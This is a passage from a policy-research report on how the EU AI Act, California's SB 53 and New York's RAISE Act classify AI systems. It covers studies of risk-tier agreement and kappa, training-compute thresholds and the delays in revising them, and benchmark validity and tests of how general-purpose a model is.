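The 2023 study provides some evidence that the draft law was unclear. Four parts of the draft, on law enforcement, product safety, critical infrastructure and employment, accounted for 35 of the 42 unclear cases. The cases would probably have been spread more evenly if thin descriptions of the AI systems had been the only problem. But appliedAI acknowledges that missing detail caused some of the unclear cases, and does not say how many.

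The 2026 study is less informative about the law because it relied on public descriptions that companies had often written to attract customers. It attributes the 69 unclassified companies mainly to missing information. When the reviewers disagreed with the models or each other, they chose the "most reasonable" tier, which may have hidden some doubts about the law. The fall in the unclear share from 40% to 11% may therefore overstate how much clearer the final Act is than the drafts.

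A fact needed to classify a system may not exist yet. The provider of the network software, for example, cannot know who will buy it next year. Legislators can sometimes make such a fact irrelevant by changing the rule. Under the later Council draft, software used only for cybersecurity would not have counted as a safety component, so this product would have been low-risk whoever bought it.

### Practitioners classifying their own systems

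People who work on a system usually know what it does, so their difficulties classifying it are better evidence about the law. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) studied 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. The researchers, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, built a website that asks questions taken from the Act and uses the answers to assign a tier. They watched eleven employees try it on systems from their own work, including one that detected fights on trains and another that estimated the voltage in local electricity grids. The other 67 used the website alone.

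The observed employees had trouble with the terms "AI system", "safety component", "direct interaction with natural persons" and "synthetically generated content". When answering the website's questions about prohibited practices, several of them considered possible misuse of their system instead of its intended use. Ten of the 11 later answered a questionnaire, and only half of the responses expressed confidence in classifying a system with the website's help. Even this result may be too favourable, because the researchers had sometimes explained questions during the sessions.

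Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the same one, which asks whether any of 20 EU product laws covers the system and requires an outside body to assess it. The difficulty often comes from the employee's limited legal knowledge, not from unclear law. A specialist in machinery regulation could answer the question for many machines, but an engineer who writes software for them may never have read the regulation. Clearer wording in the AI Act would not help that engineer much. The employees rated access to an expert as the most helpful support, although only about 9% of them clicked on the contact details.

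The researchers saw several people misinterpret terms and choose the wrong tier, but did not measure how often this happened among the 67, so the figures above are not error rates. Some of the 46 who reported no difficulty may have misunderstood a question without noticing. Employees of one industrial company may also have more trouble with product law than people elsewhere, and less with rules on credit or policing.

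appliedAI had asked for a clearer definition of "safety component" in March 2023, more than three years before legislators amended it. The new wording concerns what a component is for, so it may not settle another of appliedAI's examples, a phone app that predicts faults in lifts, where the doubt is whether the app can be a component of the lift at all. Task allocation also continued to cause difficulty. Researchers at the appliedAI Institute for Europe thought that shift-planning software might be low-risk if it used predicted customer numbers, but could easily become high-risk if it used employees' characteristics.

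### Five experts and one medical tool

None of the studies so far reports how often people working separately put the same system in the same tier. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) provide a small test of this in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*. To help evaluate a program that reads a system's documentation, proposes a risk tier and lists the requirements that apply, five experts in AI ethics gave their own views on which tiers two open-source systems belonged in.

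All five experts judged a tool that ranks job applicants' résumés to be high-risk. They disagreed about the other system, which marks out structures in medical scans and predicts statistics about the patient's body. Three considered it high-risk, one considered it prohibited and one could not tell. The difference between high-risk and prohibited matters to a provider, who may not sell a prohibited system at all.

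The program had classified the medical tool as high-risk because it might count as biometric categorisation, which roughly means sorting people by physical characteristics. Two of the experts objected that the documentation alone did not support this, though one of them had also chosen high risk. People can therefore agree on a tier while disagreeing about the reason.

All five experts had the same material, so their disagreement did not come from some knowing more about the system than others. But the program found no value in the documentation for 39 of the 44 facts it looked for, and the experts may have filled those gaps with different assumptions. The researchers chose the medical tool because its classification was contestable, so the result does not show how often experts disagree about ordinary systems. The experts were not lawyers, and they saw the program's answer before giving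 their own, which may have made them more likely to choose high risk.

### Measuring agreement

With more systems, researchers could calculate how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. Suppose two people sort the same 100 systems, each calls 80 low-risk and 20 high-risk, and they agree on 80. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 68.

| | Second person: low-risk | Second person: high-risk |
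|---|---|---|
| First person: low-risk | 70 | 10 |
| First person: high-risk | 10 | 10 |

Agreement on 80% sounds good. But if both had assigned the tiers at random in the same proportions, they would both have said "low-risk" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and "high-risk" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and so agreed 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

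kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38.

A kappa of 0 means that two people agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agreed. In this example, each person put 20 systems in the high-risk tier, but only 10 of these were the same. If one person called a company's product high-risk, there was an even chance that the other had put it in a different tier.

In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026), four raters sorted 87 of the Act's requirements, not AI systems, by whether each one addressed an AI-specific risk, a process or documentation. They reached 0.69 on a version of kappa for more than two raters, where a score above about 0.6 is conventionally called "substantial" agreement. They had first practised on 21 of the requirements and revised their instructions until they agreed well enough. The kappa for individual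 pairs, calculated for each category and overall, still ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. The raters were colleagues with similar backgrounds, and the researchers warn that their agreement shows consistency, not a correct reading of the law.

A high kappa can also be misleading when one rater has seen the other's answer. In the start-up study, the kappa between the models' tiers and the final ones is about 0.84, but the reviewers started from the models' answers. Kappa and similar measures can be low even when raters mostly agree, if nearly everything gets the same rating. The five ethics experts also scored 37 of the program's proposed requirements for correctness. Pairs of experts gave the same broad verdict 91% of the time, but a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, was slightly below zero because almost all the scores were 4 or 5 out of 5. If most AI systems are low-risk, studies of the Act's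 tiers could have the same problem, so they should report the full table of answers as well as kappa.

None of these studies can show what regulators or courts will decide. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, so the researchers had no body of official decisions to check their answers against. For *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 339 scenarios to fit tiers chosen in advance, and treated those tiers as the correct answers. An AI system then scored 0.87 out of 1 at identifying the prohibited scenarios and 0.85 for the high-risk ones, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. These scores reflect how well the system recovered the tier each scenario was written to fit, which is easier than classifying a product whose maker never thought about tiers. Some of the answers may also be legally wrong, because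 the researchers used Article 10 to help define limited-risk systems, although that article sets data requirements for high-risk ones.

A regulator could investigate why assessors disagree by asking lawyers and engineers from several countries to classify the same AI systems independently, first from short descriptions and then from complete technical files. If kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.4 to 0.8, missing facts probably caused most of the disagreement. If it stayed at 0.4, the regulator would have good reason to suspect the law's wording or the assessors' knowledge of it, and could compare the lawyers' answers with the engineers' to see which was responsible.

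## Numerical evidence on training compute as a stand-in for capability

The EU, California and New York all use training compute, the number of operations a computer performed to train a model, to identify the models that need the most scrutiny. Much of its appeal is that lawyers and engineers should be able to agree roughly on the number, even though they can put the same AI system in different risk tiers. But the laws are meant to address what models can do, and training compute is only a stand-in for that. Its usefulness depends on how closely compute is related to capability, and on whether anyone changes the threshold when that relationship changes.

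### Why lawmakers chose training compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the most detailed defence of the measure. Training compute tends to rise with capability, and developers can estimate it before training starts because they have to plan and pay for the work in advance. Large amounts of compute are also expensive. In early 2025 the European Commission put the cost of reaching the EU's main threshold at tens of millions of euros, so the threshold leaves out students and most small companies.

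Heim and Koessler add that the company that owns the computers can check the amount of training compute without learning the model's design. They also consider the measure hard to evade, because a developer that cuts its compute to stay below a threshold will usually get a weaker model. This is an advantage over definitions based on intended purpose, which a company may be able to avoid by changing its advertising.

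### Counting the operations

For an ordinary language model, a good approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. A model with one billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs

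6 × (1 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The two models had similar amounts of training text, but training the second took about 370 times as many operations because it is much larger.

Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 53,000 chips would perform 10²⁵ operations in a week. In practice, chips are idle much of the time while data is moved. At 40% of full speed, 10,000 chips would take about 13 weeks.

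EU providers may choose either method of estimating training compute. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard way to measure it, but they think the exact details don't matter much because the compute used for the largest models grows about fourfold each year. That is reasonable for most models, but a developer whose two estimates fall on either side of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, such as 9 × 10²⁴ and 1.1 × 10²⁵, will need to know which one counts.

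### What each threshold does in law

| Threshold | Source | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | European Commission guidelines | Suggests that a model is general-purpose, if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Creates a presumption, which the provider can contest, that the model has high-impact capabilities |
| One third of the original model's training compute | European Commission guidelines | Suggests that whoever modified a model has become the provider of the modified version |
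| 10²⁶ | US Executive Order 14110, from October 2023 to January 2025 | Required the developer to notify the government and share the results of safety tests |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Makes the model a "frontier model", with the heaviest duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |

The lowest threshold, from guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued in July 2025, is only a guide. A model can be general-purpose below it or too narrow to qualify above it. Under the guidelines, for example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that only transcribes speech does not qualify as general-purpose. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

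If a model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities and therefore "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the European Commission, a provider can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but the duties continue unless the Commission accepts the argument. The provider generally can't use its safeguards as evidence, because they don't change what the model can do. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

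Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues that the term "systemic risk" turns uncertainty about these models into a legal category without resolving the uncertainty, and leaves private companies to decide much of what that category covers. The compute threshold makes it fairly clear who has to assess systemic risk, but not how much of that risk is acceptable.

The one-third rule protects companies that adapt other people's models. A company would have to use about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to become the provider of a modified Llama 3.1 405B, enough to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. A hospital software company that trained it on 10 billion tokens of medical notes would use less than 0.1% of the original compute. If a company can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model used, the European Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic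 risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, New York's RAISE Act originally also covered smaller models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, if the computing cost more than $5 million. That version set the threshold for a "large developer" at $100 million in total compute spending.

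Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 19 December 2025 after negotiating amendments, which the legislature passed the following March, according to Pozza, Scott and White. The amended law uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as California, including compute for later training and fine-tuning, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It also replaces the spending test with a revenue test. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that a company counts as a large developer only if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. This moves the law partway towards regulating companies instead of models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed.

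The amended RAISE Act no longer covers distilled models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The maximum penalties also fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). MultiState concludes that both versions cover the most advanced developers, which is probably true. But the amendments removed a duty that the original law might have imposed on companies that distil another developer's frontier model and have none of their own.

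### How closely compute tracks performance

The best evidence for using compute as a stand-in for capability comes from scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many language models of different sizes and measured their "loss", which is lower when a model predicts text better. When they used compute efficiently, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute reduced loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). This pattern held over many orders of magnitude of compute.

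Loss is not the same as capability. An 11% improvement in predicting text might make no visible difference to one task but make another possible for the first time. Scaling laws give a regulator good reason to expect a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP to be generally better than a similar one trained with 10²⁴, but the regulator can't use them to determine which of the two can help with a cyberattack.

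Two models trained with about the same compute can differ considerably in capability. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind compared Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, with Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training each model took between 5 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. On a broad test of academic knowledge, Chinchilla answered about 68% of the questions correctly and Gopher 60%.

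Differences between generations of models are larger. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Her examples include Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that much smaller models such as Llama 3 8B outperformed within a year. Readers can use the formula to check how far such examples count against compute itself.

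| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Approximate compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

Llama 3 8B has about one twenty-second of Falcon's parameters but took about a fifth of the compute to train, because Meta trained it on much more text. Hooker's comparison is therefore stronger evidence against a rule based on model size than against one based on compute. Even so, a fivefold error within a year is serious for a number set by statute.

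DeepSeek-V3 is harder for defenders of compute thresholds to explain. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on it, and in January 2025 R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests. DeepSeek had used only about a third of the compute needed to cross the EU threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the view that the threshold was by then failing in both directions, because many models were probably above it while DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute.

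### The growing number of models above each line

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of published models, counts GPT-4, released in March 2023, as the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP. By June 2025 it had identified more than 30. It had also found at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might exceed that level, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. These counts are probably too low, because many developers do not publish the figures Epoch needs to estimate their compute.

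In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross 10²⁵ FLOP within months. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed that threshold by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. They also considered a moving threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run to date. They forecast that it would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

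A fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time, but it is easier to obey than a moving one, and the forecast does not measure this difference. Under a moving threshold, a developer would need to know how much compute its competitors had used, and a model that was covered when its developer planned it might not be covered by the time of release.

### Why the threshold could reasonably move either way

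Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. If the eight-month trend continued, developers could by December 2026 match what 10²⁵ FLOP bought then with

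10²⁵ / 2^(36/8) ≈ 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

Across the study's range, the answer is between about 7 × 10²² and 1.7 × 10²⁴. Models trained with far less compute than the threshold can now do what worried legislators in 2023, so a regulator concerned with a fixed level of danger should have lowered the threshold substantially.

The largest training runs have also been growing. At the fourfold annual rate in Heim and Koessler, they would become 64 times larger in three years, so a threshold that kept pace with them would rise from 10²⁵ to 6.4 × 10²⁶. The two corrected thresholds differ by a factor of more than 1,400, and better measurement cannot show which is right, because they are meant to track different things. The Act supports both. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold. But its underlying concern is harm to health,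 safety and society, and because a model does not become less harmful when a competitor releases a better one, that concern favours the lower threshold.

Heim and Koessler list further reasons to raise or lower the threshold. Raising it would be justified if research showed that models just above it pose little risk, or if society learned to defend itself. The threshold would also become more burdensome if cheaper computing brought smaller companies above it. But it might have to be lowered if more people were trying to misuse AI.

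### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer pass on some of a large model's abilities without repeating the training that produced them. When DeepSeek released R1, it also published an experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model made by Alibaba. The model scored 47% on a difficult mathematics competition after reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and 73% when it was instead trained on about 800,000 examples written or selected with R1's help. Training on the examples took well under 1% of the compute that Alibaba had already used, so the one-third rule would not have covered it, despite the very large change in the model's mathematical ability.

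Which models the thresholds miss depends partly on which compute counts towards the total. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) interprets the guidelines as requiring the total for a distilled model to include the compute used for the original model. The Commission's published answers are narrower, saying that a provider must include the compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the model that generated it.

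Suppose that Llama 3.1 405B writes a trillion tokens of private training data for a new model with eight billion parameters. Writing takes only about two operations per parameter for each token:

- generating the data takes 2 × (405 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP
- training the small model takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²² FLOP

The small model's total is about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. If the provider had to add the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the large model, the small model would be far above the threshold. Neither method is very accurate. The first leaves out the compute behind whatever the small model learned from the large one, while the second would count all of that compute for every model taught this way, however little it had learned.

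### Computation after the main training run

Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, the large initial run in which a model learns from general text. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training, that later training usually adds only about 1% to the total (14% in the largest language-model case they knew of), and that repeated measurement would be impractical. They also cite estimates that post-training improvements can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model pre-trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the EU threshold, might then perform like one trained with between 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because post-training uses so little compute, even a total that included it would barely reflect this improvement.

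The argument that later training uses little compute compared with pre-training was sound in 2024 but is now much weaker. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its chart showed reinforcement learning using about as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. The EU, California and New York all count compute from later training by the same developer, which now looks like the better choice.

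The European Commission treats every version that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, whatever the provider calls the new release, because it has not found a good way to decide which changes are significant. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A company could therefore build a much more capable version from the pre-training run of one of these models, release it in 2026, and still have until August 2027 to comply.

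None of the thresholds counts the ordinary computation people use when they run a finished model. This mattered less when a chatbot answered at once. Newer models can write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, or make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, and the user can recognise a correct answer, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is

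1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

Llama 3.1 405B would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations to make all 50 attempts at 10,000 tokens each. One A100 could do this in 22 minutes at full speed, and it is roughly a hundred-millionth of the compute Meta used to train the model. A user can thus turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, while the training compute figure used in the law stays the same.

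More attempts at a problem help only if the model has some chance of solving it. Snell and colleagues (2024) found that extra computation during use could let a small model outperform one 14 times larger on mathematics questions that the small model already sometimes answered correctly. On the hardest questions, additional pre-training was more effective. Many dangerous tasks also lack a quick way to recognise success. It is easy to see whether an attack on a computer system worked, but someone designing a biological weapon can't safely try 50 versions.

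Accounting for the compute used to run a model would be difficult, because the developer does not know in advance how much each customer will buy. The EU can partly address this by designating individual models, because the criteria include a model's autonomy and access to tools. SB 53 provides no equivalent power.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these errors. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale risk. They reply to Hooker that a threshold should only identify the models that deserve a closer look, and that capability tests should then determine what safeguards each one needs. Matteo Pistillo and co-authors defended a similar role for compute in 2025. On this view, it doesn't matter much in the EU that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, because both were almost certainly above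 10²⁵ and would have gone on to capability tests.

Using compute as a first filter works well for harmless models above the threshold. Their developers must run some tests and, in the EU, can ask the Commission to release them from the additional duties. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, which may never be tested. If the filter catches 80% of dangerous models and the tests identify 90% of those, the whole process finds only 72%. Better tests could not raise that figure above 80%. Anyone who uses compute this way should therefore prefer a low threshold with light initial duties.

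The laws follow this design to different degrees. In the EU, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations mostly have to evaluate them and manage any risks they find, and the Commission can exempt a model above the threshold or add one below it. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model only by whether its training compute exceeds 10²⁶ operations, regardless of how capable or dangerous the model proves to be. This is easier to defend than it would be in a stricter law, because SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish information and report incidents.

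Hooker's own proposals include thresholds that adjust over time and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. These are compatible with using compute as a first filter, and Heim and Koessler also recommend updating thresholds and adding other metrics. The remaining dispute is mostly over whether compute is good enough to use alone until those metrics are ready. It probably was for models like those of 2023, but distillation and computation done while a model is in use have since weakened the case.

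### What has happened to the revision clauses

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the EU's threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this by delegated act, without a new law. Thresholds are meant to be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk (European Commission's *Recital 111*). But Article 51(3) sets no date for a revision, and the Commission itself judges when one is necessary.

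In January 2025 France asked for the threshold to be updated before the rules on general-purpose models began to apply that August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). Germany also wanted a higher threshold, which would ease the burden on local companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief governments in September on updating the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*).

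The rules took effect with the threshold unchanged. In February 2026 an internal Commission note still listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, but gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority (LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026)). By April the Commission had not committed to an update, and Bertuzzi described the threshold as outdated. The Digital Omnibus amended much else in the Act that July but did not change the threshold, which is still 10²⁵ in the European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. It does not seem to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold by early December 2026.

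The delay in revising the compute threshold is some evidence against the theory, drawn from Crootof and Ard, that lawmakers correct broad definitions sooner than narrow ones. Two large governments and several companies with an obvious interest had been asking for a narrower rule for almost two years, and the official responsible could have acted without new legislation. The missing criteria may help explain the delay. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶, models such as Llama 3.1 405B would lose their presumption of high-impact capabilities, and the Commission would have to identify the dangerous ones individually. Companies also value a stable threshold, and the case for lowering it is about as strong as the case for raising it. The delay therefore shows that a revision clause can go unused, but not that the Commission has knowingly kept the wrong threshold.

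Thresholds have changed much faster before anyone had to comply with them. The Commission's working paper of spring 2025 suggested 10²² as the indicator of a general-purpose model, and the final guidelines raised it tenfold within months (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). New York rewrote its definitions about three months after the governor signed them and nine months before they were due to apply. Executive Order 14110 required the US Commerce Department to replace the order's interim 10²⁶ threshold with the department's own technical conditions and update them regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished.

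California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour compute over tests of capability, which are slower and harder to check. The legislature has to enact any change the department recommends. SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set new thresholds itself from 2027.

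The RAISE Act takes effect on the same day that California's first recommendations are due. If California then changes its threshold, New York will have to either make the same change or give up the common definition it adopted in March 2026.

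## Research on measuring capability, autonomy and understanding

A regulator that finds training compute too crude a measure can test what models do. Article 51 of the EU AI Act allows this by having high-impact capabilities evaluated using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". But a benchmark, like compute, is a proxy, and its score helps a regulator only if the benchmark measures the ability the rule is about.

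### Whether benchmarks measure the right thing

Psychologists developed the concept of construct validity for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. For AI, it is the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for a claim about the ability in question. For example, GSM8K is a well-known set of school mathematics problems that its developers offered as a way to study "informal reasoning". But a model also has to read each problem correctly and do the arithmetic, so it may get one wrong even if its reasoning is sound. It may also answer correctly from memory if the problem was in its training data. Other researchers found that models did significantly worse on new problems of the same kind.

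For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts assessed 445 papers that introduced a language-model benchmark, selected from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness. Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues are much less critical of the GSM8K benchmark, which they consider a generally valid test of school mathematics but a less clear one of logical reasoning.

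Many benchmark designers had also used whatever questions were available. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle larger ones.

When two experts independently assessed 46 of the papers in the review, their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.52 on a version of kappa. The review covered papers only up to 2024 and left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, so it may not describe the tests that regulators see most often.

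In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether the benchmarks were valid. If two benchmarks measure the same ability, they should rank the models in a similar order, and benchmarks of different abilities should agree less. After excluding eight benchmarks for technical reasons, they found that reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as with other reasoning tests. Benchmarks of safety properties such as bias often agreed weakly or not at all, even when meant to measure the same thing. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the scoring format (for example, multiple choice or written answers graded by another model) predicted agreement better than the subject did.

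Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias test, seems to measure mostly reasoning. In a typical question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym and asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, so a regulator could mistake an improvement in reasoning for an improvement in fairness.

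The overlap between reasoning and knowledge can be explained by general ability. Newer AI models tend to be better at most things, just as children's reading and arithmetic both improve with age although they are different skills. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for general ability, so their results don't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same. The results do show that current benchmarks give a regulator little help in telling the two apart.

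### Turning "general-purpose" into a test

Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, had 15 outside experts work on ways to apply the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In October 2025 it released six of their studies, which do not represent the Commission's position.

For one of these studies, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, worked out how to test whether a model "displays significant generality" and can perform a wide range of tasks competently. They took a list of 14 cognitive abilities, inspired by a theory of human intelligence, and selected four domains:

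- attention and search, such as finding the relevant fact in a long document
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, such as generalising from examples
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They accept that other selections would be defensible. Theirs leaves out planning, which matters a great deal for agents.

The framework then scores each domain separately. A language model follows written instructions to rate how much of each ability a question demands. To measure logical reasoning at level 3, evaluators use questions that demand that level of logic and discard any that demand more than level 3 of any other ability. Otherwise the model being tested might fail a logic question because it could not understand a difficult text. Its score in a domain is the level at which it succeeds half the time. This avoids a weakness of percentage scores, since 80%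 means something different on an easy benchmark than on a hard one.

Finally, evaluators combine the domain scores. Suppose that a model scores 5, 5, 5 and 1. The three usual kinds of average give different results:

- arithmetic mean: (5 + 5 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 4
- geometric mean: (5 × 5 × 5 × 1)^(1/4) ≈ 3.3
- harmonic mean: 4 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/5 + 1/1) = 2.5

With a pass mark of 3, the model is general-purpose under the arithmetic and geometric means but not under the harmonic mean, which penalises a weak domain most heavily. A rule requiring a pass in every domain would also exclude it, while one requiring three passes out of four would include it. No experiment can determine which formula is correct, because the Act does not specify whether a model with one serious weakness is general.

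In practice, the choice of average made little difference for the models Burden and colleagues examined. This fits Desai and colleagues' finding that models tend to be good or bad at several things at once.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.56 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
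| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled from DeepSeek's R1 | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |

The pass mark matters much more. Burden and colleagues leave it to policymakers, but suggest that 4 matches what people intuitively regard as a general-purpose model, such as GPT-4o. Strictly applied, a pass mark of 4 would narrowly exclude GPT-4o. It would also exclude Llama 3.1 405B, whose training compute is almost four times the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Under the Act, only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk, so neither set of duties would apply to Llama. A distilled model with about one twenty-ninth as many parameters would still count as general-purpose.

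A mark of 4 is also hard to reconcile with the Act's recitals, under which a model counts as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data in the usual way. Llama 3.2 1B has just over a billion parameters and scores 1.61. The legislators apparently had a much lower standard in mind than the experts did, and better tests could not have shown which standard to use.

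Burden and colleagues want to define the levels by comparing models with people. Level 3 could stand for questions that one person in 1,000 can answer, and level 4 for one in 10,000. On that scale, a pass mark of 4 would be a very demanding interpretation of "competently". Checking the higher levels directly would require testing tens of thousands of people, so the researchers propose extrapolating from easier questions. Somebody would also have to choose the comparison group, because a chemistry question is much easier for chemists than for the general public.

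The European Commission says the experts' work informed its July 2025 guidelines. However, its indicator of a general-purpose model is based on an amount of training compute and a list of output types, which a company can check without running any of these tests.

### Identifying the most advanced models

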